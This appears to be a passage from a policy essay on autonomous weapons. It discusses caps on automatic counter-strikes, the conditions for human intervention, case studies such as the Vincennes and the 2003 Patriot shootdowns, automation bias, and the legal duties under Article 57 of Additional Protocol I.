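A cap would still weaken deterrence somewhat. An enemy may doubt that leaders will dare to order a second, larger strike, and an automatic reply removes that doubt. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. In RAND's wargame, players changed the autonomy settings of their systems to show resolve, and a cap on automatic force would weaken that signal. But an automatic reply would also follow a false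 alarm, and the more certain the reply, the less chance anyone has to correct the mistake.

Waiting may also be dangerous. The first attack might destroy the weapons or headquarters the victim needs to respond, or troops might seize an island before the cabinet can meet. A state can reduce this risk by spreading out its forces and protecting its communications, which many states do anyway. A state that cannot do this has a real reason to set a higher cap on its machines' counter-attacks.

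A rival would find such a cap hard to verify. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition, such as the Harpy, may switch between strikes authorised by a person and strikes carried out by its AI, depending on the mission. The explosions look the same to an outside observer. A government could also evade the limit by having an officer approve whatever the system proposes.

Another way to protect deterrence is to keep the size of the cap secret. An attacker could not calculate exactly how large a counter-attack to expect, although it might work out the limit from a few small attacks. But a rival cannot copy or trust a limit it does not know about. A secret cap would therefore protect a state mainly against its own machines' errors and would do little to produce restraint on both sides.

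Limiting the number of automatic replies may work better than setting any single ratio for their size. Suppose each side's machines may reply only once, with up to three times the force they perceive. If both sides overestimate by a fifth, the first reply is 3.6 times the first blow and the answer to it is about 13 times. Any further reply needs a human decision. The total is about 18 times the first blow, compared with 32 times after ten replies that each aim only to match the perceived attack, with the same overestimate. The reply is large enough to hurt an attacker, and the exchange cannot keep growing automatically. But the largest blow comes early, so this rule would be dangerous where false alarms are common. A fixed budget of missiles also stops the growth, because its size does not depend on the enemy's last blow.

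Opponents should also disregard threats that the state could not lawfully carry out, such as purely punitive strikes. But a strict cap would also forbid some lawful replies, such as Britain's recovery of the Falklands. Capping only automatic counter-attacks would avoid this, because people could still order such an operation.

It is harder to say whether a state should adopt a cap if its rivals refuse. The news site Breaking Defense reported on a tabletop game run by two American research institutes, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution. The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety protocols for uncrewed vehicles even if China refused to agree or broke its word. But those protocols help vehicles avoid collisions, and China would gain little by exploiting them. A rival could exploit a cap on a state's whole response much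 more easily.

A limit that applies only to automatic replies is closer to the collision rules, because a state benefits when its own machines cannot turn a misread radar signal into a battle. The patrol ship's government could order its system to attack nothing beyond the launcher, whatever the coastal state does, and would lose little deterrence as long as its enemies believed its leaders were able and willing to order further attacks.

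## What it takes for a person to be able to intervene

A government that caps only automatic replies relies on people to order anything larger. The second proposal also requires that a person be able to stop the automatic replies. Even with an off switch on the console, the officer on the patrol ship can intervene only if she can change what the system does before the damage is done. Whether she can depends on what she is trying to stop and how late she learns of it.

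### Five forms of control

Suppose the ship's system selects the launcher on the coast and prepares to fire a missile at it. People can control this strike in five ways:

| Form of control | When it applies | If the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Before she activates the system | The system follows whatever limits it has |
| Approving | Before each shot | The missile stays on the ship |
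| Vetoing | Between target selection and launch | The missile launches |
| Aborting in flight | Between launch and impact | The missile hits |
| Deactivating | At any time while the system is on | The system goes on firing |

A system that requires an officer to approve a strike can have the same screen and the same two buttons as one that lets the officer veto it. But if the officer doesn't respond because they are distracted, wounded or unsure, the first system will not strike and the second will.

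A person can abort a strike in flight only if the weapon can receive commands after launch, and many weapons cannot. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), traces such weapons back to Fido, an American torpedo of 1943 that homed in on the sound of German submarines and could not be recalled once an aircraft had dropped it.

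Turning off the system prevents further shots but does not stop a missile already in the air. It may also leave the ship defenceless against the next drone, so an officer who suspects a mistake has a strong reason to keep the system on. Designers can fit separate switches for interception and counter-strikes so that she can stop counter-strikes without disabling the ship's defences.

Limits set in advance give people some control over a weapon but do not let them intervene, because the limits cannot reflect anything people learn later. Such limits can still be enough for some weapons. CNAS describes CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979 that was anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. Nobody supervised it after activation, but the risk of a mistake was very low because there were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships,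 and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. CNAS therefore rejects the view that human control is meaningful only if someone can deactivate a weapon at every step of an attack.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, agree that one standard cannot suit every weapon. They contrast Iron Dome, which destroys incoming rockets, with the newer version of the Harpy, which can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours without any human action, during which civilians may enter the area. But they would require a high level of human control by default, and allow less only for particular weapons and uses that states have agreed on. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use a weapon without human intervention. A state could probably meet that burden for CAPTOR, but could not meet it for a weapon that searches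 a populated coast for nine hours.

### Four conditions for a real ability to intervene

To stop a strike, an officer needs a working control and a link that carries her command, enough time, enough understanding, and the authority to act. Any of these can be missing even when the others are present. Park covers all but authority. He says operators must be able to perceive and understand the information the system provides, have time to review it and act before a violation occurs, and know how the weapon performs and how to correct it.

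The command link can fail even when the operator sees everything. Suppose she is supervising an uncrewed patrol boat from shore. A jammer near the boat drowns out her commands, but the boat's video still reaches her because her receiver is far from the jammer. She watches the boat aim at a fishing vessel and has two minutes to stop it, but the boat never receives her order.

On a crewed ship, a cable connects the console to the launcher, so jamming does not block the operator's commands. But if a missile is seconds away, the operator may not have time to intervene, even if the controls work perfectly.

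It is harder to check from outside whether an operator understands the system than whether she has the time and authority to intervene. Suppose her screen shows a red symbol labelled "hostile, 94%", and she has three minutes and full authority. If she does not know that the developers never trained the software on the local ferry, the number gives her no reason to look again.

Finally, an operator may see the mistake but need a superior's permission to cancel the strike, and the superior may not answer. Armed forces can reduce this risk by letting many more people stop a strike than start one. Toyota similarly lets any worker on its assembly lines pull a cord to call for help and, if necessary, halt production. Formal permission is of little use, though, if operators expect to be punished for wrongly stopping a strike but not for wrongly carrying one out.

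### How much time a missile leaves

A ship's radar 15 metres above the water first detects a missile flying at a height of 5 metres when it is about 25 kilometres away, because the curve of the earth hides it until then. The missile then reaches the ship in about 82 seconds at 306 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, or in about 25 seconds at 1,020 metres per second, three times the speed of sound.

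A person gets only part of that time. Suppose the system needs five seconds to detect the missile and track it reliably, and three more to classify it. The interceptor averages 700 metres per second and must hit the missile at least one kilometre from the ship. If D is the distance at which the radar first detects the missile, d the minimum distance for interception, v the missile's speed, u the interceptor's speed and t the time for detection and classification, the time left for a person is (D − d)/v − d/u − t. These assumptions are invented, but they give an idea of the scale:

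| Seconds | Missile at 306 m/s | Missile at 1,020 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Until the missile is 1 km away | 78.4 | 23.5 |
| Interceptor flight | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Detection and classification | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Left for a person, if the ship fires once | 69.0 | 14.1 |
| Left for a person, if the ship keeps time for a second shot | 62.6 | 3.2 |

The last row assumes that the crew needs three seconds to see whether the first interceptor has hit. To allow for those three seconds, that interceptor must meet the missile further out, so it has to launch earlier.

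In three seconds, an operator can press a button but cannot work out whether the radar has found a missile. A rule that the system must wait for the operator's approval before firing would probably leave the ship undefended. With a veto instead, the ship can defend itself, but the operator has too little time to judge whether to use it. Against the fast missile, the decision a person has time to consider is whether to switch the system on beforehand.

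The slower missile leaves the officer about a minute, which is enough for a veto if she already knows what normal traffic looks like. If four such missiles arrive together, she has about 16 seconds for each.

A state can gain more time by detecting missiles earlier. An aircraft whose radar finds the missile at 100 kilometres adds about 74 seconds against the fast missile and four minutes against the slow one. This does not help if the enemy fires from a coast only ten kilometres away.

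### Waiting before a counter-strike

The coastal battery in reply 3 is fixed in place, so it will still be there if the officer waits ten minutes before ordering a strike. In the meantime, the ship can go on shooting down drones. She could use the time to check for villagers with a drone's camera, call headquarters, or find out whether the coastal state admits to the attack.

The risk of waiting is that the battery fires again and hits the ship. If there is a 5% chance that it fires within those ten minutes, and the ship stops nine attacks in ten, waiting adds a 0.5% chance of a hit. If one alarm in twenty is false and a ten-minute check exposes half of the false ones, waiting has a 2.5% chance of preventing an unjustified strike. These numbers are also invented, and a government might care more about its own ship than about a foreign battery. Still, a short wait often seems worth the risk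 when the target cannot move and the ship's defences work.

Waiting is riskier when the target is mobile. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired missiles and then drove their launchers into hiding. The United States responded by developing LOCAAS, a small autonomous weapon that could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles for launchers. According to CNAS, Pentagon leaders accepted that some launchers might escape and never fielded the weapon, because they considered the risk of hitting the wrong target too high.

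### The USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system can fire at incoming aircraft and missiles automatically, but that day it was the captain, Will Rogers, who decided to fire.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. The ship's data tapes showed an aircraft that climbed steadily to 13,500 feet and sent only a civilian identification code. But the crew told Rogers that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, and later that it was speeding up as it descended towards the ship.

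The equipment contributed to the first mistake. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield, and queried its identification signal. He had to move his receiver's setting by hand, so it stayed on the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. He then read a military code, which probably came from an aircraft on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. Fogarty recommended looking for a way to make the setting follow the selected aircraft automatically.

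In the second mistake, a petty officer called out falling altitudes while his own screen showed rising ones. Navy doctors suggested the cause was "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was so convinced he was tracking an F-14 that he unconsciously made the data fit. The senior air-defence officer passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him. The first wrong altitude report came only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, and the large screens he was watching could not show altitude.

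Rogers had a working control and the authority to hold fire, and he had already refused to shoot when the aircraft was 20 miles away. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of the threat. But he was also fighting Iranian gunboats with one of his guns out of action, and General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, estimated that he effectively had less than a minute to decide.

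Other people had better information or more authority than Rogers but did not stop him. One officer stood up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgment. The captain of the *Sides*, a nearby frigate, judged that the aircraft was no threat, but the *Vincennes* had tactical control of his ship. Rogers's superior could have refused permission to fire, but he had no usable live data from the *Vincennes*, so he could not check the claim that the aircraft was an F-14. He approved the attack on condition that the ship first warn the aircraft.

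The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis, and Crist called the last altitude report possibly "pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this report was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield and ignoring warnings. Fogarty's view is more convincing, because he also described altitude in his report as one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile. All three were judging their own armed forces, and the investigators had no access to Iranian evidence such as the flight recorder.

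CNAS attributes the disaster to cognitive overload among the ship's commanders and suggests that software which combined the data better might have prevented it. Such software might well have corrected the altitude, but Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify an aircraft's type. A fully automatic system would still have had to deal with an unidentified aircraft that did not answer, and its settings would have determined whether it fired.

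### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. According to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, the software misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. These aircraft were two of only eleven targets (18%) that American Patriot units fired on in the war.

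The Tornado crew was returning to base in Kuwait. Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament, contains a minister's summary of the official inquiry, which found that the battery had followed its self-defence rules and misidentified the jet. Contributing factors included a failure of the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly and overly wide criteria for recognising anti-radar missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* says that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

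The crew therefore had a control, some time and the authority to hold fire, but not enough understanding. Hawley, an Army psychologist, writes that tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but that operators' training did not include this information. The Army's own inquiry described a culture of "trusting the system without question". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

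Blaming only the operators would be unfair. Hawley argues that they did what the Army had trained them to do, and that the causes went back to decisions designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. As Patriot became more automatic, the crew's job changed from operating it to supervising it, but training and staffing did not change to match.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but that in Iraq its batteries faced nine enemy missiles amid about 41,000 friendly flights. Even if the software misclassified only one in 10,000 friendly flights as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and an operator who trusted every alarm would be wrong about almost a third of them.

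The Board recommended more operator control, and Hawley also recommended crews with more expertise. The *Vincennes* incident shows why expertise matters. The crew had full control but trusted their own false account of events over correct data. A person who can intervene protects against a machine's errors only if she can recognise them, and she may add errors the machine would not have made.

Such accidents still happen. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which also carries Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea during operations against the Houthis in Yemen. Both crew members ejected and survived.

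### Experiments on automation bias

Hawley attributes the Patriot crews' behaviour partly to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Many experiments on this bias have been small and confined to the United States. A larger one tested 9,000 people in nine countries, who judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

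People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and claims that the system had been thoroughly tested also affected how much they relied on the AI.

This suggests that a short introductory course might make operators worse at supervising a weapon if it gives them confidence in the software without teaching them where it fails. But the participants were members of the public, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The researchers chose a task for which they saw no reason to expect real operators' attitudes to differ substantially. They may be right about attitudes, but a survey can't reproduce the Patriot crews' years of drills that rewarded quick firing.

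### Approval in name only

Automation bias can reduce human approval to nominal control, which Park compares to a "rubber stamp". Park would restrict weapons under nominal control in the same way as autonomous ones, which makes sense because the approval adds no protection.

The best-known allegation of this kind comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, the database that marks suspected members of armed groups. According to the report, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently. The six sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot establish how common the practice was.

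If the account is accurate, the officers had a control and the authority to refuse, but neither the time nor the information they needed. At 20 seconds each, one officer could process 180 names an hour. Lavender reportedly had a 10% error rate in testing. At that rate, 18 of the 180 names would be wrong, and checking the target's sex would catch hardly any of them. The targets were often at home, so the officers did not have to decide as quickly as they would against an incoming missile. The army could have allowed more time, as it could for nearly any counter-strike on a target that is not about to attack.

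A log of how often operators reject the software's proposed targets could help detect nominal control. If the software is wrong about one target in ten and an operator rejects one in a thousand, she is missing almost all of its errors. A higher rejection rate doesn't prove that she is catching them, since she may be rejecting the wrong targets. Inspectors could insert known false targets into training exercises and count how many she stops. Hawley quotes a related recommendation from the Defense Science Board's full report, that Patriot crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

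### When the enemy jams the link

If a weapon depends on a radio link for human control, an enemy can remove that control by jamming the link. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the weapon does when it loses contact. Making it stop lets the enemy disarm it by jamming, but if it carries on, nobody can stop it while the link is jammed.

Park would forbid lethal force after a loss of contact and allow only non-lethal weapons for self-defence. He would also bar an uncrewed submarine that is out of contact from firing torpedoes, but let it clear mines. This rule is sensible for counter-strikes but may be too strict for interception, depending on what counts as a lethal weapon. An uncrewed boat that shoots down a drone is unlikely to kill anyone, and if the rule stopped a jammed boat from doing so, the enemy could jam every boat before attacking it. A better default would allow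 interception to continue but block counter-strikes until contact returns.

In the war in Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link to small attack drones as they approach a target, so manufacturers have added software that steers the drone over the last stretch. Once the pilot has lost contact, she cannot abort the attack, even if she saw a civilian beside the target just before the picture disappeared. Both sides also fly drones that trail a thin glass fibre, which carries commands and video and is immune to radio jamming. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but it keeps the pilot in control until impact.

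LOCAAS posed the same choice. CNAS notes that a data link would have let an operator approve attacks, but would also have raised the weapon's cost and created new weaknesses for an enemy to exploit. Requiring human intervention therefore has military drawbacks, which are greater for cheap weapons that armies want to use in large numbers.

### One operator, many systems

Armed forces also want one person to supervise many weapons, because people cost more than small drones. Robotics researchers use a simple formula to estimate how many machines one operator can manage. They divide the time a machine can run without attention by the time each check takes, then add one. If an uncrewed boat can run without attention for five minutes and a check takes 20 seconds, one operator can supervise 300/20 + 1 = 16 boats.

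This estimate assumes that the boats need attention one after another. In an attack, all sixteen may need a decision at the same time, and the last would wait five minutes for the operator to reach it. The slower missile leaves her 63 seconds, enough to deal with three boats. The other thirteen cannot defend themselves if every shot needs her approval, and they fire without review if she has only a veto. A navy would not discover this problem by testing the arrangement when few boats need attention.

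More operators would help, but they need to share what they know, which the crews of the *Vincennes* and the *Sides* failed to do. A single command that halts every counter-strike but leaves interception on would take a second or two to give, however many boats the operator supervises, whereas approval becomes slower with each added boat. She would still have to notice that something was wrong with one of the sixteen boats, and the halt would also stop counter-strikes by the fifteen that were working properly.

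## Why the ability to intervene is treated as a minimum

A rule that someone must be able to stop a weapon is less demanding than a rule that someone must approve every shot. Supporters therefore present the ability to intervene as the least that states should accept. They argue that the legal grounds for a strike can lapse, that a person must answer for the result, that a machine should not decide who dies, and that faults repeat at machine speed. These arguments do not all support the same rule. A time limit would address part of the concern about lapsed grounds, but the moral objection to machines deciding who dies would require much more than the ability to stop a weapon.

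### When the grounds for a strike lapse

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I obliges an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. *IHL principle of precautions in attack*, a guide from the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia, explains that armies cannot rely only on their earlier estimates of harm and must take account of changes on the ground. Suppose the officer on the patrol ship fires a missile at the coastal battery, and a school bus stops beside the battery a minute before impact. If she sees the bus and can steer the missile into the sea, she has to do so.

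Other rules can make a strike unlawful after launch. Soldiers who surrender or collapse from their wounds become protected within seconds. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it to fire. A civilian truck that an army borrows to carry troops is a lawful target only while the army is using it. A ceasefire may forbid strikes that were lawful before it took effect.

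For self-defence, Roscini gives three examples of when a person must be able to interrupt a response that AI has decided on:

- **Someone detects an error.** An early-warning system might, for example, mistake unusual activity on a rival's computer networks for the start of an attack.
- **Means short of force become feasible.** The coastal state might disown the crew that launched the drones and offer to arrest them. If the victim first has to demand that the attacker stop, a system that decides alone must send the demand itself or leave a person enough time to do it.
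- **The UN Security Council takes measures that protect the victim.** They have to be effective. The Council demanded Argentina's withdrawal from the Falklands the day after the invasion, but Argentina stayed, and Britain went on relying on self-defence.

The Council will hardly ever act while a missile is in the air, so its measures matter mainly for a system that stays active for days. On this point, Roscini draws on *AI Warfare and the Law* (2025) by Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer.

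One objection to this minimum is that armies lawfully use many weapons that nobody can recall. An artillery shell stays in the air for about a minute. Early Tomahawk cruise missiles flew for up to about two hours and could not take new orders in flight. If Article 57 made every weapon without a recall function illegal, it would outlaw most artillery, and no state reads it that way. According to the ICRC, the duty is to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack, and nothing feasible can stop a shell once it has been fired.

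Autonomous weapons can differ from these in how long they operate and in what their users know at launch:

| Weapon | Longest time without a human decision | What the user knows at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | About a minute | The place it should hit |
| Early Tomahawk | About two hours | The building it should hit |
| Newer Harpy | Up to nine hours | The search area and the kind of radar |
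| Anchored sea mine | Months or years | The location and the kind of ship |

Suppose that each hour there is a 2% chance that a strike on a given target will become unlawful. The chance that this happens before impact is about 0.03% for the shell, 4% for the Tomahawk and 17% for a Harpy that searches for the full nine hours. The gunner can also keep a drone above the target and hold fire until the last moment, but the Harpy's user cannot, because she does not know which radar it will find. This is a good reason to treat long searches differently from shells, although the Tomahawk's two-hour flight to a known building falls somewhere in between.

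How much Article 57(2)(b) requires also depends on when an attack begins, and lawyers disagree about that. The ICRC says it begins when a person activates the weapon, so the duty to cancel would last the whole nine hours. If it began only when the weapon selected a target, the duty might last a few seconds. The ICRC reasons that people can assess an autonomous weapon's strikes only before activating it. It also notes that the 1996 rules on landmines apply from when someone lays a mine.

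Even on the ICRC's reading, a duty to do what is feasible does not clearly require a state to build a weapon that can receive a stop command. The ICRC partly fills this gap with the separate duty to take precautions when choosing weapons. If two autonomous weapons would be effective and only one allows rapid intervention, the attacker may have to use that one. But this duty does not help if the navy has only the weapon that does not allow rapid intervention.

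The traditional solution for weapons beyond anyone's control is to make them become harmless on their own. A 1907 Hague convention required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them, and torpedoes to become harmless once they had missed. The ICRC wants something similar for autonomous weapons. It says users should be able to monitor and deactivate them, and a weapon that does not allow this must be able to destroy or neutralise itself. The ICRC therefore treats the ability to intervene as a strong default with a fallback, not as an absolute minimum. The fallback is adequate for a ceasefire that starts at midnight, but it would not protect a school bus that unexpectedly entered the target area.

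### Who answers for the result

If a weapon kills people unlawfully, someone should have to answer for it. Boothby notes that machines have no criminal responsibility, and that a commander who is unaware of a crime lacks the intent and knowledge that international crimes require. On this argument, keeping a person able to stop the weapon ensures that someone could have prevented the harm.

Critics reply that the commander who launched the weapon is already responsible for what it does. The ICRC, which wants stricter rules, agrees that a human always decides whether to launch a weapon and carry out an attack. A commander who sends an untested weapon into a crowded port is culpable for that choice even if she never sees the target. Her state is also responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation, even if no individual is guilty.

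The gap in responsibility is therefore narrower than the argument implies. It is clearest when a careful commander uses a well-tested weapon that does something nobody foresaw. But a shell with a hidden defect can leave the same gap, and people usually call that an accident. Autonomy may make the gap more common, because software can fail in more ways than a fuse.

Boothby looks for responsibility along the whole supply chain, including designers, manufacturers, testers, legal reviewers and the people who pass information to users. He would ask whether an act lay within a person's duties, whether the person fell short of the required standard, whether harm resulted and what primarily caused it. If the patrol ship's system destroyed a fishing boat because the testers had never tried it against wooden hulls, and the manual did not mention this, the testers would have fallen short of their standard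 but the officer would not. Being able to switch the system off would not change that unless she had a reason to do so.

Having a human supervisor can also make the assignment of responsibility less fair. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. An officer with three seconds to veto a shot could easily end up in that position. Concern for responsibility supports giving the officer a real ability to intervene, but a state could also meet much of that concern by keeping good records and naming a responsible person for each stage, so it is a fairly weak argument for requiring an off switch.

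### Whether a machine should settle who dies

Many people think it is wrong for a machine to choose a human target, even if the choice is lawful and accurate. They say that someone who understands what a death means should make that decision, and that sorting people by sensor readings violates their dignity.

Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, adds an argument from the law of war. That law permits force against legitimate targets but does not require it, so the ability to hold fire when the law allows shooting is an important restraint. George Orwell wrote that, in the Spanish Civil War, he did not shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench and holding up his trousers with both hands. The law would have let him fire, and a gun that fires at every lawful target would have killed the man.

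Roscini gives a graver example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. As American depth charges exploded near a Soviet submarine, its commander wanted to launch a nuclear torpedo. Another officer was not convinced that war had begun and overruled him. Accounts of what happened on board differ. Roscini wonders whether AI would have been as cautious, though he also cites the view that human decision-makers can be proud, vengeful and prone to overreact.

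The main objection is that machines might kill fewer people, because they do not fire out of panic or revenge. Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, accept that precise autonomous weapons may save lives, but note that an offence against human dignity could offset this gain. They also warn against confusing precision, a property of the weapon, with proportionality, which depends on the circumstances. A missile can hit its aim point and still kill the wrong people if the system chose the wrong house.

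Nobody has shown that autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians than human crews in places where civilians and soldiers mix. If they did, killing eight civilians where human crews would have killed ten, it would be hard to justify the two extra deaths by appealing to dignity. But that would be a reason to let machines choose targets, not to remove a person's ability to stop a strike. Suppose a system plans 100 strikes, five of which would hit civilians by mistake, and its operator stops two of those five along with three lawful ones. Intervening does more harm than good only if the three lawful strikes would have saved more people than the two mistaken ones would have killed. The captain of the *Vincennes* started a mistaken strike, which a person who can only stop strikes cannot do.

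The moral argument also supports a stricter rule than an ability to intervene. If it is wrong for a machine to decide who dies, it is still wrong when an officer could have stopped the strike but was not paying attention. Anyone who accepts the argument should want either a person to choose every human target or a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC proposes such a ban, partly for ethical reasons. The argument does not apply to shooting down a drone with nobody on board.

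### Faults that repeat at machine speed

A software fault can affect every weapon that runs the software, whereas human gunners make mistakes one at a time. Suppose ten gunners on ten boats see the same fishing vessel, and each has an independent 1% chance of mistaking it for a launcher. There is about a 10% chance that at least one fires, and almost no chance that all ten do. If the boats instead run identical software that fails on this kind of vessel 1% of the time, there is a 1% chance that all ten fire, and otherwise none do. The average number of wrongful shots is the same, but the software's come in rare groups of ten, so the ability to stop the boats after the first shot is more valuable than it would be with human gunners.

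Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues likewise warn in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that one malfunction can set off a chain of unintended attacks. They add that operators supervising weapons from hundreds or thousands of miles away know less about the situation and have less time to respond. They list safeguards including remote deactivation, limits on operating time, and geofencing, which keeps the weapon inside a set area. Faults are more likely in war because the enemy tries to hack or deceive the weapon. The ICRC also mentions unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's.

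An example from finance shows how hard it can be to intervene. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, carried out about four million unwanted trades in 45 minutes and cost the company more than $460 million. Its staff were present and able to act, but did not understand the fault. They made the problem worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working properly.

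An operator who needs a minute to recognise a fault will be too late to prevent the first wrongful shots. In that minute, a launcher that fires every five seconds could release twelve missiles. A fixed limit of three missiles would prevent the other nine, but the system could still fire all three at a ferry. A state therefore has good reason to want both a fixed limit and a person who can intervene.

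The opposing argument is that waiting for a human to act can lead to the loss of a ship and its crew. According to CNAS, the US Navy began automating air defence in response to the intense kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby and did not fire, and 37 sailors died.

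This objection is strong against requiring approval for each shot, but much weaker against a veto, which does not delay firing. The remaining danger is that an operator wrongly stops the system and a real missile gets through. A navy can reduce that risk by training operators and by requiring a second action to confirm the stop when the incoming object is very fast.

### Required by law, desirable as law, or prudent

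People often confuse three claims about the ability to intervene: that current law requires it, that states should adopt a new rule requiring it, and that sensible armed forces would want it anyway.

No widely accepted treaty sets a general rule that humans must be able to intervene in a weapon's operation. The ICRC comes close to stating one, because it derives a need for timely intervention from the duty to cancel or suspend attacks. But it says only that the rules on precautions "may" require a different weapon, and it acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law. Roscini is firmer about self-defence, but he requires the ability to interrupt only where AI itself decides to use force. Boothby says that no law was made specifically for AI and asks whether someone, such as the operator, can apply the ordinary rules on targeting.

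The ICRC reports that human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, but this practice does not settle whether the law requires that ability. A practice becomes customary law only if states follow it because they believe they must, and a navy has many other reasons to want to be able to switch a weapon off. The rules on precautions are still binding, even though their wording is flexible. Queguiner argues that they set clear standards of conduct and that their wording only reflects the inevitability of mistakes. Present law is best read as requiring an ability to intervene where it is feasible and would reduce civilian harm, but not in every weapon.

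The debate over new law goes back to 2012, when the campaign group Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It said that they could not meet legal standards and would undermine other safeguards for civilians. The ban would also cover weapons supervised so little that nobody is effectively in control, but not every weapon that can fire without human approval. Schmitt (2013) replied in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* that if the weapons cannot meet those standards, customary law already prohibits them.

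Other writers defend the existing rules. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* explains that international law applies whatever technology a state uses. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly and misunderstand the rule that attackers must distinguish civilians from military targets. On this approach, the lack of an off switch may make particular uses of a weapon illegal, but it does not by itself make the weapon illegal.

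Schmitt's reply is a good answer to the claim that only a ban could make an indiscriminate weapon illegal, but it does not address the ICRC's argument that a treaty would make the law clearer. Two navies that accept Article 57 may still disagree about whether it obliges them to install a data link. Since 2021 the ICRC has called for binding rules that would require effective supervision and timely intervention "to the maximum extent feasible", though states could still disagree about what is feasible.

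*An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons* argues that there is less need for new rules, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already contains the kind of measures the UN General Assembly has called for. But the directive binds only the US armed forces, and the American government can change it on its own.

The claim that an ability to intervene is prudent needs the least legal argument. It rests mainly on the danger of repeated faults, and someone who agrees with Schmitt about the law can accept it. Under this claim, a government could still leave the data link off a cheap weapon, which a strict legal minimum would not allow.

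### An exception for intercepting unmanned objects

The strongest case for an exception is the interception of missiles and drones. They have nobody on board who could die or surrender, and a ceasefire does not oblige a crew to let an incoming missile hit them. The remaining worry is that the system may misidentify its target. In 2003 a Patriot battery mistook a crewed Tornado for a missile. In 1996 a Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both of the aircraft's crew members survived.

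An exception for "unmanned objects" would therefore depend on a classification that the system can get wrong. Defining the exception by how the object moves would be safer. No passenger aircraft flies five metres above the sea at three times the speed of sound, so the system is unlikely to kill travellers if it fires automatically at something that does. A propeller-driven drone flying at 50 metres per second could be confused with a light aircraft, but if the radar detects it ten kilometres away, the crew has 200 seconds to check. The exception is most necessary against fast missiles, which are also the hardest to confuse with civilian aircraft. Large groups of slow drones are harder to deal with, because the crew has to divide those 200 seconds among them.

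Even against fast missiles, the officer on the patrol ship should keep her off switch. The exception would excuse the navy only from giving her enough time to judge each shot. It should apply within a set distance of the ship and end after a few hours unless she renews it. It should not cover strikes on the launcher, whose crew could die. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive similarly exempts some defences against sudden or massed attacks from a special senior review if they target equipment and not people, but an operator must still supervise them.

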